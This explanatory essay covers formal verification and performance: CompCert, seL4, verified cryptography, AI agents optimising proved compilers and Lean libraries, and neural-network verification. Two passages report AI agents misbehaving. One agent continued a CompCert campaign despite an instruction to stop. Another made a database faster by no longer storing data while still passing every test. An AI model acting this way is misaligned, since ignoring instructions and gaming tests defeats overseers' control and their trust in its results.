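Copying the first iteration of a loop saves no time in itself, but it means that values which stay the same throughout the loop, such as the address of a row in a table, are already in registers when the loop starts. Another compiler pass can then remove the repeated calculations from the loop. This pass also relies on an unproved search, which collects equations such as *x* = *a* + *b*, and a proved checker, which confirms that they hold.

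| Processor | Average gap with GCC -O2 before | Average gap after | Largest gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARM Cortex-A53 | 31% | 10% | 87% |
| Kalray KV3 | 21% | 8% | 88% |
| RISC-V Rocket | 43% | 29% | 184% |
| Intel Xeon | 53% | 21% | 189% |

The "before" column is calculated from the average savings Monniaux and Six report, which range from 10% to 21% of processor cycles. On three of the four processors, these two additions closed more than half the gap. The new pass for repeated calculations took about 4,200 lines, including a supporting library. It took about 53,000 lines to build an alternative design with similar abilities, which keeps the program in a special form during optimisation.

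Validation shifts some of the extra time from running programs to compiling them. In 2009, Jean-Baptiste Tristan and Leroy built a validator for another way of moving calculations out of loops and proved it correct. The validator never became part of CompCert, partly because it took too long on large functions.

In *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, Rinard (2026) had a coding agent write three simple compiler optimisations twice. One version had a full proof. The other was unproved code that produces a certificate for each result, which a proved checker then verifies. The full proofs took roughly ten times the effort. The agent also chose slower algorithms for the fully proved versions because they were easier to prove correct. One analysis repeatedly swept through the whole program. Rinard had the agent replace it with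 one that revisits only the affected instructions, and the replacement ran 35 to 393 times faster.

Even after such repairs, the fully proved version of one optimisation took almost ten times as long as the checked version on the program that was slowest to compile. On a very small program, the proved version took about a third as long as the checked one, because it had no certificate to check. In the checked version, the checker accounted for over 90% of the time in both cases. These figures measure compile time, and the three optimisations on their own did not change the speed of the compiled programs. In the wider project, Rinard's young verified compiler produces code that takes on average 2.18 times as long to run as code from GCC's Fortran compiler at -O2, even with all its optimisations switched on.

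### seL4

Translation validation can also cover an entire ordinary compiler. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof of correctness, once tried compiling it with CompCert. According to a reply in the forum thread *Compiling seL4 with CompCert*, this made the kernel slower. The kernel's proofs and CompCert's might also be based on slightly different meanings for C. The developers therefore compile with GCC and use a separate tool to prove that the machine code matches the source, which gives users GCC's speed without having to trust GCC. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) reports that this covers 9,500 lines of C. But such a tool has to be tuned to the compiler, and Monniaux and Six point out that by 2021 nobody had applied this one to any other program.

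Verification did not make the kernel itself slow. Programs on seL4 communicate by sending messages through the kernel, so the time per message matters most. In 2009 its developers measured 224 processor cycles for a one-way message. OKL4, an unverified commercial kernel of the same family, needed 206 cycles on the same kind of chip with hand-written assembly and 756 with ordinary C. The seL4 figure relied on a special fast path, written in C for the most common messages, and the developers finished its proof a few years later.

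### Cryptography

Verified code has done best in cryptography. HACL\* is a library whose developers write and verify each routine in a language called F\*, then translate it into C. In 2017 it was as fast as the best C code in two popular unverified libraries, but 1.1 to 5.7 times slower than the fastest hand-optimised assembly. Mozilla started using parts of it in Firefox that year.

Fiat-Crypto, from MIT, generates the arithmetic for elliptic-curve cryptography from short general algorithms with proofs. The generated code was competitive in speed with specialised code, and Google adopted it for the library that handles encryption in Chrome and Android. A later extension, CryptOpt, makes random changes to the assembly code and times each version on the processor it will run on. A checker that has itself been proved correct then confirms that the fastest version still computes the right function.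 CryptOpt's code ran faster than GCC's output from the same source, and in 2023 it set speed records on recent Intel processors for the arithmetic behind two widely used curves.

Amazon's s2n-bignum library contains hand-written assembly routines for arithmetic on very large numbers, with proofs about the machine code itself. In 2024 Amazon reported that new routines raised the number of RSA signatures per second on its Graviton2 processor by 33% to 94%, depending on key length.

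Arithmetic for Curve25519, a popular elliptic curve, shows how a proof can help programmers write faster code. The curve uses numbers up to 2<sup>255</sup> − 19. A program can store such a number as five pieces of 51 bits, each in its own 64-bit word. Adding two numbers can make a piece grow beyond 51 bits, and the program must eventually carry the excess into the next piece. But each word has 13 spare bits, so the carrying can wait. Even a sum of 2<sup>13</sup> = 8,192 numbers fits, because

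8,192 × 2<sup>51</sup> = 2<sup>64</sup>

and each piece starts out below 2<sup>51</sup>. Real routines mix additions with multiplications, which use up the spare room much faster. A programmer who carries too late gets wrong results, perhaps on so few inputs that random tests would never find one. A cautious programmer therefore carries more often than necessary. With a proof that tracks the largest possible value of every piece, the programmer can safely leave out every carry that isn't needed.

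A proof can also make a safety check unnecessary. Rust programs normally check that each position in an array exists before they read it. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes jxl-rs, an image decoder that skips one of these checks to save time. Jonathan Protzenko of Google proved that the position is always valid, so the decoder can safely skip the check.

### Amazon's authorisation engine

Amazon Web Services has an engine that decides whether to allow each customer request, about a billion times a second. Over four years, Amazon's engineers wrote a replacement in Dafny, proved that it meets its specification and translated it into Java. They put it into service in 2024, and it was three times as fast as the old engine.

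The threefold gain is that of a new program over an old one, so it does not isolate the effect of the proof. A careful rewrite without proofs might have been just as fast. The proof gave the engineers enough confidence to replace such a critical program, and they say they can now deploy further optimisations with the same confidence. The gains from s2n-bignum need the same caution, since its assembly code would run equally fast without a proof. A company might hesitate, though, to trust its customers' keys to unproved code that few people can review.

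For Cedar, a newer Amazon language for writing access rules, engineers prove properties of a model written in Lean, while customers use a separate program written in Rust. Every night the two must give the same results on about 100 million random tests, and no new version ships unless the model, proofs and tests are up to date. In de Moura's slides, the Lean model averages 5 microseconds per test and the Rust program 7. The model has about a tenth as much code, so it may do less work, but these figures are no evidence that proved code has to be slow.

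### How far the good results extend

Most of these successes involve small pieces of code whose purpose hardly changes. A standard defines exactly what an encryption routine must compute, and that definition stays the same when engineers rewrite the routine for a new processor. At Microsoft, engineers update the proofs of the SymCrypt library as they add versions for particular chips. Much cryptographic arithmetic also has no loops or branches once a tool has written it out in full, so checking it doesn't require the loop invariants that made proof-carrying code difficult. Because these routines run so often, even a small gain in speed can justify months of work.

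Few ordinary programs offer all of these advantages. CompCert's results are a better guide to how much verification would slow them down, because it compiles almost any C program and its developers could not tailor the proof to each one. Even a general-purpose tool can slow some programs very little, as CompCert did with SQLite.

The authorisation engine is a partial exception. No published standard defined what it had to do, and customers relied on the exact behaviour of the old engine, including its oddities, so Amazon's engineers had to work out the specification from the old program. Before switching, they compared the old and new engines on 10<sup>15</sup> real requests.

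## AI agents improving software that must stay proved

AI agents can now write both an optimisation and its proof, so proved software can improve without people writing either. The most detailed evidence comes from the CompCert compiler. In 2026, three AI models tried to make the programs it compiles run faster and could keep a change only if the compiler's correctness theorem still held.

### Moving CompCert to Lean

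Wang and colleagues first had AI agents translate the CompCert compiler and its proofs from Rocq into Lean, which took about six weeks. One person directed the agents with 1,071 messages, only three of which gave technical guidance. The agents turned about 149,000 lines of Rocq into 392,000 lines of Lean. They used at least 83.5 billion tokens, the pieces of text that language models process.

The agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements from Rocq to Lean, and other agents compared the translations with the originals. This review was essential because Lean cannot check that a theorem still means what it meant in Rocq. The review and repairs took 59% of the tokens. The agents then worked through 4,908 proof obligations. An automatic run left 471 unfinished, and a person guided the agents through those.

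Some proofs failed because the translated program was wrong. In one case, converting the number 1.0 to a longer format and then to an integer gave 0. The agents proved that the theorem was false, so they knew to repair the program instead of continuing to look for a proof. If the gate had reported only "no proof found", they would not have known which to do.

Programs compiled with the finished port ran as fast as those compiled with CompCert, but the port was slow to compile them. Its first version was too slow on some programs to complete practical tests, because the agents had chosen simple implementations that were easy to formalise. They then sped it up without changing what it computes. For example, one routine updated a large table before it had finished reading the old contents, which forced Lean to copy the whole table. The agents avoided the copy by having the routine read everything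 first. At release, the port still took about twice as long as CompCert to compile a program.

### Three models, 24 hours each

Wang and colleagues then gave each model 24 active hours with the Lean version and 24 with the Rocq version. The models had to make compiled programs faster while keeping the theorem intact and compile time within limits. The tests used 29 small programs and six larger ones from SPEC, a standard benchmark suite. The six larger programs had ten inputs in total. All figures are relative to the original CompCert.

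| Model | Version | Running time, small programs | Running time, SPEC inputs | Compile time | New proved passes | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Lean | −11.7% | −6.9% | 2.05× | 3 | 2,833 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Rocq | −2.3% | −2.2% | 1.05× | 0 | 252 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | Lean | −5.0% | −8.9% | 1.87× | 0 | 136 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | Rocq | −0.8% | −2.3% | 1.06× | 0 | 128 |
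| Kimi K3.1 | Lean | −2.3% | −1.5% | 2.00× | 0 | 23 |
| Kimi K3.1 | Rocq | −0.6% | −1.9% | 1.05× | 0 | 27 |

Most of the extra compile time in the Lean rows was there before the campaigns began. Astra's starting version took 1.73 times as long as CompCert, and its optimisations added about 19%, compared with 5% in Rocq.

The running times also include differences that the models did not cause. All three Lean campaigns started from the same version of the compiler. Across all 39 workloads, the programs it compiled took 1.8% less time than CompCert's in Astra's measurements, 3.2% less in DeepSeek's and 0.4% more in Kimi's. That spread is as large as some of the gains in the table. Only Kimi's measurements used identical inputs for both versions and fresh timings of the original CompCert.

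Measuring each campaign from its own starting point removes most of this problem. On that basis, Astra cut running time by 8.9% in Lean and 2.3% in Rocq, DeepSeek by 2.9% and 1.2%, and Kimi by 2.5% and 1.0%. Every model still did better in Lean, but Astra's lead is smaller than in the headline figures. DeepSeek's results need extra caution because in both runs it came across records of earlier optimisation work and carried on despite an instruction to stop.

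### What Astra added

The largest single gain came from loop unrolling, which lets the compiler optimise across successive passes of a loop. A version that made four copies of the loop body cut average running time by 3.7% compared with the version before it.

Astra also added path splitting. Suppose a program sets *x* to 2 in one branch and to 3 in another, then calculates *x* × *x* after the branches join. Because *x* could have either value there, the compiler has to leave the multiplication in the program. If each branch gets its own copy of the code that follows, the compiler can replace the multiplication with 4 in one copy and 9 in the other.

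Both optimisations copy code and redirect jumps between the copies, so Astra wrote one general copying routine for both. The routine's proof matches every instruction with its copies and shows that registers and memory stay the same. The proof holds whichever copies the program goes through, so Astra could change the rules for what to copy without proving anything again. Monniaux and Six had separated the choice of loops from the correctness argument in much the same way.

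The third new pass swaps neighbouring instructions to reduce the number of values the processor must hold at once. Suppose the old program calculates *x* = *a* + *b* and then loads *y* from memory, and the new one loads *y* first. After one step, the old program has *x* and the new one has *y*, so the usual proof fails because it requires their states to match at every step. Astra's proof keeps track of the half-finished pair until both instructions have run and the states match again.

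Another part of the program might jump straight to the load. If Astra had swapped the two instructions in place, that jump would also have run the addition. Astra therefore put the swapped pair in a separate block and kept the original load for other jumps.

Only about half of Astra's gain came from steps that introduced or extended these passes. The rest came mainly from new rules for inlining and register use. DeepSeek and Kimi relied entirely on such changes, which needed no new proved pass. In a compiler designed like CompCert, an agent can therefore make useful changes without proving much.

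A compiler with a valid proof was not always usable. One of DeepSeek's Lean versions could not compile SQLite because it rearranged blocks of code in a way that a validator rejected. The theorem covers only successful compilations, so it took a test to reveal the problem. The next version fixed it.

### How much of the gap with GCC remains

Wang and colleagues compared running times with GCC but not with LLVM, the other major free compiler framework. They used Clang, LLVM's C compiler, only to check correctness. Combining their GCC timings with Astra's results gives a rough picture of the agent's progress.

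| Program | CompCert compared with GCC -O2 | Astra's Lean version compared with GCC -O2 |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite (database) | 1% slower | 9% faster |
| 29 small programs (average) | 26% slower | 11% slower |
| Zstd (compression) | 39% slower | 15% slower |
| NAB (molecular modelling) | 52% slower | 37% slower |
| TeaLeaf (heat conduction) | 59% slower | 42% slower |
| LBM (fluid simulation) | 54% slower | 49% slower |
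| Neutron (particle transport) | 119% slower | 111% slower |

Here "slower" means extra running time and "faster" means time saved. The two sets of measurements come from different days, so the second column is approximate.

In one day, the agent closed more than half of the years-old gap on the small programs. This supports the view that CompCert lacked many optimisations because adding them took a lot of labour. Unrolling loops was clearly not enough for the physics simulations, since Neutron still takes more than twice as long as with GCC.

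Astra could measure these programs while it worked, and some of its rules are narrow, such as one that applies extra unrolling only to certain loops that contain a division. Wang and colleagues found no code that recognised particular benchmarks, but they did not test the gains on unseen programs. The evidence for speed therefore still comes from a benchmark, which carries the same risk of overfitting as a test gate.

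### Compression libraries in Lean

*Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a similar process for lean-zip, the Lean version of zlib. AI agents repeatedly rewrote the library to make it faster. A change could go in only if Lean still accepted the proof that decompression restores the original data. Benchmarks then determined which versions were worth keeping.

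In a July 2026 benchmark by Kim Morrison, the project's leader, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of test files in 4.57 seconds, while a Rust library took 5.77 seconds. Other highly optimised libraries were faster still, and lean-zip used more memory. The proof therefore did not stop the agents from overtaking one ordinary library. It is harder to tell whether it kept them from catching the fastest ones, because the benchmark did not include a version of lean-zip that agents had optimised for as long without a proof.

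Since the theorem does not require the compressed file to be small, the benchmark has to measure file size as well as speed. Otherwise an agent could gain speed by compressing less.

ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes how Adam Langley wrote a decompressor in Lean for Zstandard, a newer compression format. Part of the decompressor moves through a table of numbered states. In each state, it outputs a symbol, reads a few bits and adds them to a base number to find the next state. In a table with states 0 to 15, a state that reads two bits and has a base of 12 leads to a state from 12 to 15. If its base were 14, it could lead to state 17, which does not exist.

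Checking for this at every step would slow a decoder down, so a fast decoder relies on the table being right. Langley had AI models prove that the table builder never produces a faulty entry and that it has other properties, such as giving each symbol the right number of states. The work took about 20 minutes and used a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription's quota. The models had to change the table builder first, because Langley had written much of it in a step-by-step style that Lean's proof tools handle less well.

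The finished decompressor is ten times slower than the standard Zstandard program. Langley wrote it to learn Lean and calls it a toy, so its speed is poor evidence of what agents could achieve. But the gap shows how much optimisation a Lean program may need to compete with established software.

### Assembly code that nobody reviews

Programs written in Lean depend on Lean's compiler for much of their speed. Agents can avoid this dependence by writing assembly and proving that it matches a simpler Lean specification. Langley also tried this, but it worked only for tiny functions. One small example needed more memory than Langley's computer had, and neither Langley nor the AI models could get further.

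Four months later, the maintainers of several widely used cryptographic libraries released Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library that AI models wrote entirely in assembly. It runs on six processor architectures, and for each one the developers have a Lean description of what the instructions do. The models prove that each routine computes the specified function and that its running time does not depend on secret data. If it did, an attacker could learn the data by timing the routine.

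People still have to review the descriptions of the algorithms and processors, which the models also drafted, but not the assembly or the proofs, however complicated the optimisations. The developers say that once such a foundation exists, language models are very good at making the code faster step by step and then proving the result correct.

*FizzBuzz at the Frontier* (Gopinathan, 2026) reports a quantitative result. FizzBuzz is a children's counting game in which players replace multiples of 3 with "Fizz", multiples of 5 with "Buzz" and multiples of both with "FizzBuzz". Programmers compete to print its output as fast as possible, and the record for a human-written program had stood at 224 GB a second since 2024.

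Gopinathan's agents first wrote a proved version in assembly, then tuned it repeatedly. The final program has 1,053 lines, and a single Lean theorem covers every byte it prints with up to 64 threads. Its slowest run reached 334 GB a second, faster than the best run of any human-written program on the same machine. The earlier programmers did not have to prove anything, so the proof requirement did not keep the agents from setting a record in this contest. An agent without that requirement might have written an even faster program, but Gopinathan compared the proved program only with human-written ones.

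Like cryptography, FizzBuzz suits this method because its specification is short and stable.

### Blocked changes and slower rounds

The CompCert campaigns provide some evidence about how long each round takes with a proof gate. Each campaign lasted 24 hours. Astra built 106 candidate versions of the Lean compiler that passed the full proof check, or about one every 14 minutes, and 40 of the Rocq compiler, or one every 36 minutes. The two campaigns used similar numbers of tokens.

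Wang and colleagues suggest that this helps to explain why Astra gained more in Lean. A crude calculation supports them. If the Rocq gain of 2.3% had scaled with the number of versions, 106 versions would have brought about 6%, much of the 8.9% that Astra gained in Lean. Both campaigns had to preserve essentially the same theorem, so how much a proof gate limits improvement may depend heavily on how quickly an agent can get changes through it. However, each model ran only one campaign in each language, and the difference could also come from the proof libraries, code organisation or luck.

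It is much harder to tell how many good changes the gate blocked. The counts of 106 and 40 include only versions that passed. A failed version is a missed improvement only if the optimisation was correct but the agent could not prove it. Versions can also fail because the optimisation is wrong or the code has an ordinary error.

Even a complete list of failures would leave out the changes an agent never tried because their proofs looked too hard. Astra wrote three new passes in Lean and none in Rocq, possibly for this reason. Rinard's coding agent similarly chose slower algorithms because they were easier to prove correct.

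Wang and colleagues did not run a control without the proof gate, which would help to separate these effects. In such a control, the same model would work on the same compiler for the same 24 hours, but changes would only have to pass CompCert's 139 correctness tests. Other agents would then try to prove each accepted change correct. Some changes would turn out to be wrong, which is the damage a proof gate prevents. Others would be correct but too hard to prove in the time available, which are the improvements a proof gate misses. Counting the versions built would show how much time the proofs had taken.

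Results from agents that work without proofs are a poor substitute. Woolf (2026) reports in *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries* that agents made Rust code 2 to 20 times as fast, depending on the task. These gains are much bigger than Astra's, but a routine for one task may leave far more room for improvement than a compiler that has to handle almost any C program. Some ungated gains are also false. Lorica describes an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the database still passed every test. A proof gate would have caught this only if the specification required the database to keep its data.

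*UnderPar* (Chen, 2026) describes a loop in which agents shorten existing Lean proofs without changing the theorems. A shorter proof is valid exactly when Lean accepts it, so a proof gate rejects a good edit only if Lean runs out of time or memory. The impossibility theorems for gates do not apply here, because checking a proof does not require predicting what a program will do.

These edits could also make later rounds faster. Chen's system cut the length of 60 proofs by 74% and the work Lean does to process them by 80%, with at most $3 of model use per proof. Simple text edits achieved some of the improvement without AI, raising the average score on 47 problems from 33.2 to 39.8 before the first call to a model. Nobody has yet reported the effect of such shortening on a project as large as CompCert, where a faster proof check would let an agent try more changes in a day. Lean FRO (2026),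 the organisation that develops Lean, also expects compact proofs to make better training data for the AI models that write the next ones.

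## What can be proved about neural networks, and the accuracy it costs

The agents in the previous section changed ordinary code, not the neural networks in their own language models. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and improving a language model usually means changing billions of them. A proof gate for such changes requires a property to prove and a practical way to prove it, and developers lack both for most of what a network does.

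### No specification and no fast exact check

Developers train a network when they cannot write down the rule they want. Nobody has a formula for which grids of pixels show a cat, and "a helpful answer" is even harder to define. Proposals to specify safety for whole AI systems try to supply some of these missing definitions, but today's verification tools check much narrower properties. The most common is local robustness, which means the network's answer for a particular input, whether right or wrong, stays the same under every change to that input below a set size.

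Even a narrow property can be hard to check. A typical neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies ReLU, which replaces a negative total with 0. Each neuron is therefore either on or off, and 300 neurons could in principle have 2<sup>300</sup> combinations of states. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that exact checking is NP-hard even for networks with one layer and simple specifications. An extended version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), covers networks that use only ReLU. No known algorithm solves every problem of this kind in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size.

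Verifying a network is difficult because a network can encode a logic puzzle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes test problems that do this with a single hidden layer. Each input is a number from 0 to 1 and stands for a variable that should be false (0) or true (1). Half of the network evaluates a logical formula, and its output reaches 1 if the formula holds. The other half gives a positive output if any input lies strictly between 0 and 1. Proving that the first output never reaches 1 while the second is 0 therefore proves that the formula has no solution. A fast exact checker for networks would also solve such puzzles quickly.

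### How bounds loosen with depth

Most tools therefore calculate approximate bounds. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, finds the lowest and highest value that each neuron could take, one layer at a time. Suppose two neurons receive the same number *x*, between −1 and 1, and the network adds their results:

*h*<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(*x*), *h*<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(−*x*), *y* = *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub>

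Here *y* is the absolute value of *x*, so it never exceeds 1. But each neuron on its own can reach 1, so the interval method gives an upper bound of 2. It doesn't account for the two neurons never being on together, much as the eBPF verifier lost the relationship between a record's start and its length.

The error grows as layers are added. The network can calculate 2*y* − 1, which again lies between −1 and 1, and feed the result into a copy of the same two neurons. The interval method's upper bound on this result is 3 after the first block, 7 after the second and 15 after the third. After ten blocks it is 2,047, although no input produces more than 1.

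Splitting the input at 0 removes the error. The second neuron is off when *x* is at least 0, and the first is off when *x* is at most 0, so the upper bound for *y* is 1 in both cases. But with ten blocks, the input has 1,024 pieces on which every neuron stays on or stays off, so computing exact bounds can take a lot of work. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, warns that approximate methods can make "stupid mistakes" because their bounds are so loose, but says they work well in practice.

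The strongest tools combine tighter bounds with selective splitting. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, bounds each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers, so it captures some of the relationships between neurons. It then splits the problem only where the bounds are still too loose.

### How large a network the tools can check

In the competition's main track, thirteen tools worked on 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. Its results depended much more on the type of network than on its size:

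| Network | Weights | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

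The VGG16 result shows that a tool can prove something about a network with 138 million weights, but the 18 problems concern small changes to particular images, in some cases to a single pixel. The transformers are more relevant to language models, which use the same basic design. Their developers limited them to two or three layers to make verification possible, and the transformers classify only about 60% of small photographs correctly.

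Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This is weak evidence. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the problems, had removed most of those with known counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "proved" would have scored just as well. ACT also gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers in the main track.

Such errors matter for a proof gate because these tools usually return a verdict without a certificate that a small checker could verify. Users must then trust the whole tool, even though bugs in its graphics-processor code or rounding errors could make the verdict wrong. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require certificates. Vibecheck, which placed second, made no recorded errors in the main track and settled 3,108 problems. Its developers built it in two months, mostly by having an AI model write the code.

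### Accuracy with and without a guarantee

Image classification provides the best measurements of how much accuracy networks lose in exchange for a guarantee. A network's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no small change to the image alters the answer. Researchers usually measure it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

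Researchers limit the size of a change to an image in two ways. The first caps the change in each colour value, for example at 8 of 255 levels. The second caps the overall distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. A distance of 36/255 allows one value to change by 36 levels, or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image to change by about 0.65 levels each.

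| Images | Allowed change | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same network | Ordinary accuracy without the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Distance 36/255 | 81.7% | 92.7% | about 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 levels per value | 66.0% | 83.5% | about 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels per value | 35.5% | 57.2% | about 96% |
| ImageNet | Distance 36/255 | 41.2% | 57.0% | about 84% |
| ImageNet | Distance 1 | 22.4% | 41.0% | about 84% |

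The distance results come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), and the others from Ladner and colleagues. The last column gives approximate figures for well-known networks trained only on the dataset in question. Models trained on far more data exceed 99% on CIFAR-10 and 90% on ImageNet. The guarantee therefore lowers accuracy by a few percentage points for tiny changes to small images, and roughly halves it for larger changes to ImageNet photographs.

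The two groups of networks get their guarantees differently. Hu and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant, as Scrivens's verifier did, except that theirs limits how much the output can shift when the image changes, not when the weights do. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. If *L* is the constant, the answer cannot change within a distance of

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · *L*)

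The factor √2 accounts for one score falling while the other rises. One run of the network produces both the answer and this guarantee.

Keeping *L* small is difficult. The constant for a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants, so 20 layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of about a million, which makes the guaranteed distance too small to be useful. LipNeXt avoids this by building every layer from operations that never increase distances, such as rotations and shifts. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) compares an ordinary network with a network of this kind on one image. The ordinary network's top class starts with a large lead of 10.2 but loses it within a distance of about 0.07, while the Lipschitz-bounded network's answer is guaranteed to stay the same up to a distance of 0.24.

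This loss of accuracy has been shrinking as networks grow. LipNeXt, which has up to 2 billion weights, certifies 22.4% of ImageNet images at distance 1, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network with 51 million weights. On a subset of ImageNet with 400 classes, making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%.

The certificate also depends on calculating *L* correctly. One common method approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the guaranteed distance too large. Brau and colleagues report that a team verifying a certifier in Dafny found exploitable errors in the reference code of an earlier system. In one demonstration, a network was certified on 98.42% of test digits even though attacks succeeded within the supposedly safe distance.

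The networks in the other group use certified training. During training, the developers calculate interval bounds for each image and penalise the network if the worst scores within those bounds would give the wrong answer. This trains the network to keep its bounds tight. Since intervals overestimate how much an attack can change the scores, the method used here mixes this penalty with one based on actual attacks. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN then checks the finished network.

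### How much of the loss comes from the proof

A certified network can lose accuracy because robustness is hard to achieve, because it is hard to prove, or because training favours networks that are easy to prove robust. The results for CIFAR-10 at 8 levels help separate these causes. α,β-CROWN proved the answers for 35.5% of images and ran out of time on 1.3%. The network's true robust accuracy is therefore at most 36.8%, so a perfect verifier would add at most 1.3 percentage points. On another 20% of images, the network classifies the original correctly, but a small change makes it give a wrong answer.

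Networks can be much more robust than this if their robustness doesn't have to be proved. Adversarial training searches for damaging changes to each training image and trains the network to resist them. According to Brau and colleagues, the best network trained this way reached 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against known attacks, again at 8 levels. By this comparison, robustness lowers accuracy by about 22 percentage points, and requiring proof of it lowers accuracy by another 38.

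The second figure is probably too high, because the attack-tested network was trained on 300 million generated images and better attacks might still lower its score. Generated images help certified networks too, and on CIFAR-10 each doubling of the training data adds about 5 points of certified accuracy. Still, most of the accuracy lost to provability seems to come from certified training, since the final check left few images undecided.

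The verifier matters more at 2 levels. Widening the network raised ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4% but lowered certified accuracy from 66.0% to 60.3%. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of images for the wider network and 6.6% for the narrower one. True robust accuracy could therefore be as high as 74.6% for the wider network and 72.6% for the narrower one. A gate that required certified accuracy to rise would reject the wider network even if its true robust accuracy were also higher.

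Theory does not show that provable networks must be inaccurate. Brau and colleagues explain that Lipschitz-bounded networks of a common type can approximate any single-output function that obeys the same bound. A similar result holds for interval analysis, though *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* notes that the known construction is probably exponentially large. The practical problem is finding good networks of this kind by training.

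### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives up certainty and puts no restrictions on the network. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two most common answers have probabilities *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub>, the result cannot change within a distance of

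(σ / 2) · (Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>A</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>B</sub>))

As before, Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, the guaranteed distance is about 0.64. The formula is exact, but the system can only estimate the two probabilities by sampling, so a certificate may be wrong. Such a certificate is the kind of evidence a statistical gate uses in a self-improving system.

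According to Hu and colleagues, the chance of a false certificate is usually below 0.1%. Certifying one image takes thousands or tens of thousands of runs of the network, so researchers mostly test the method on 1,000 images or fewer.

In return, smoothing works with large, accurate networks. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise before classification. They certified 71% of ImageNet test images at a distance of 0.5, whereas LipNeXt certifies 41.2% at a distance of 0.14. Carlini's team used a classifier trained on more data, but the gap suggests that much of the accuracy loss on ImageNet comes from requiring certainty. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that diffusion-based methods still lead on ImageNet, though its own method runs 9 to 12 times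 faster.

### Compact proofs about small transformers

Local robustness concerns one input at a time. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves how accurate a network is over all its possible inputs. The researchers trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. The most direct proof runs the network on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs and gives its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. No such proof is feasible for a language model.

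Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a trained network calculates its answers, allowed shorter proofs. The transformers turned out to give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and then copy the number that gets the most. One proof uses part of this explanation to check only sequences with at most three different numbers, and shows that the results also hold for all other sequences. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation and check even less.

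| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Rely on more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one technique for tightening the bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

The first step is worthwhile, since it makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof further lowers the guarantee much more. Among the 102 types of proof that Gross and colleagues tried, one of the shortest guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%.

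The cause is similar to what makes intervals grow with depth. A real network contains small irregularities that no explanation covers. In practice they largely cancel out, but a proof that doesn't account for how they interact has to assume the worst combination, and these worst cases add up across components. Better explanations gave tighter guarantees, but parts of the network remained unexplained even for this very simple task.

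*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for judging interpretability research, because an accurate and simple explanation should lead to a short proof with a tight bound. A follow-up by Wilson Wu and colleagues examined networks with one hidden layer that combine elements of a mathematical group. Their proof took about a third as long as running the network on every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

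These methods are far from covering language models. The length of the 34-million-operation proof grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, compared with 64 numbers for these transformers, and that difference alone would make the proof nearly 500 million times longer. GPT-2 also has at least 12 layers, and errors could add up across them.

### Small controllers

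Proof works much better for small networks with a clearly defined task. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and researchers have trained 45 small networks to reproduce its advice. Each has 300 neurons and takes five inputs that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft. One required property is that the network never outputs "no conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

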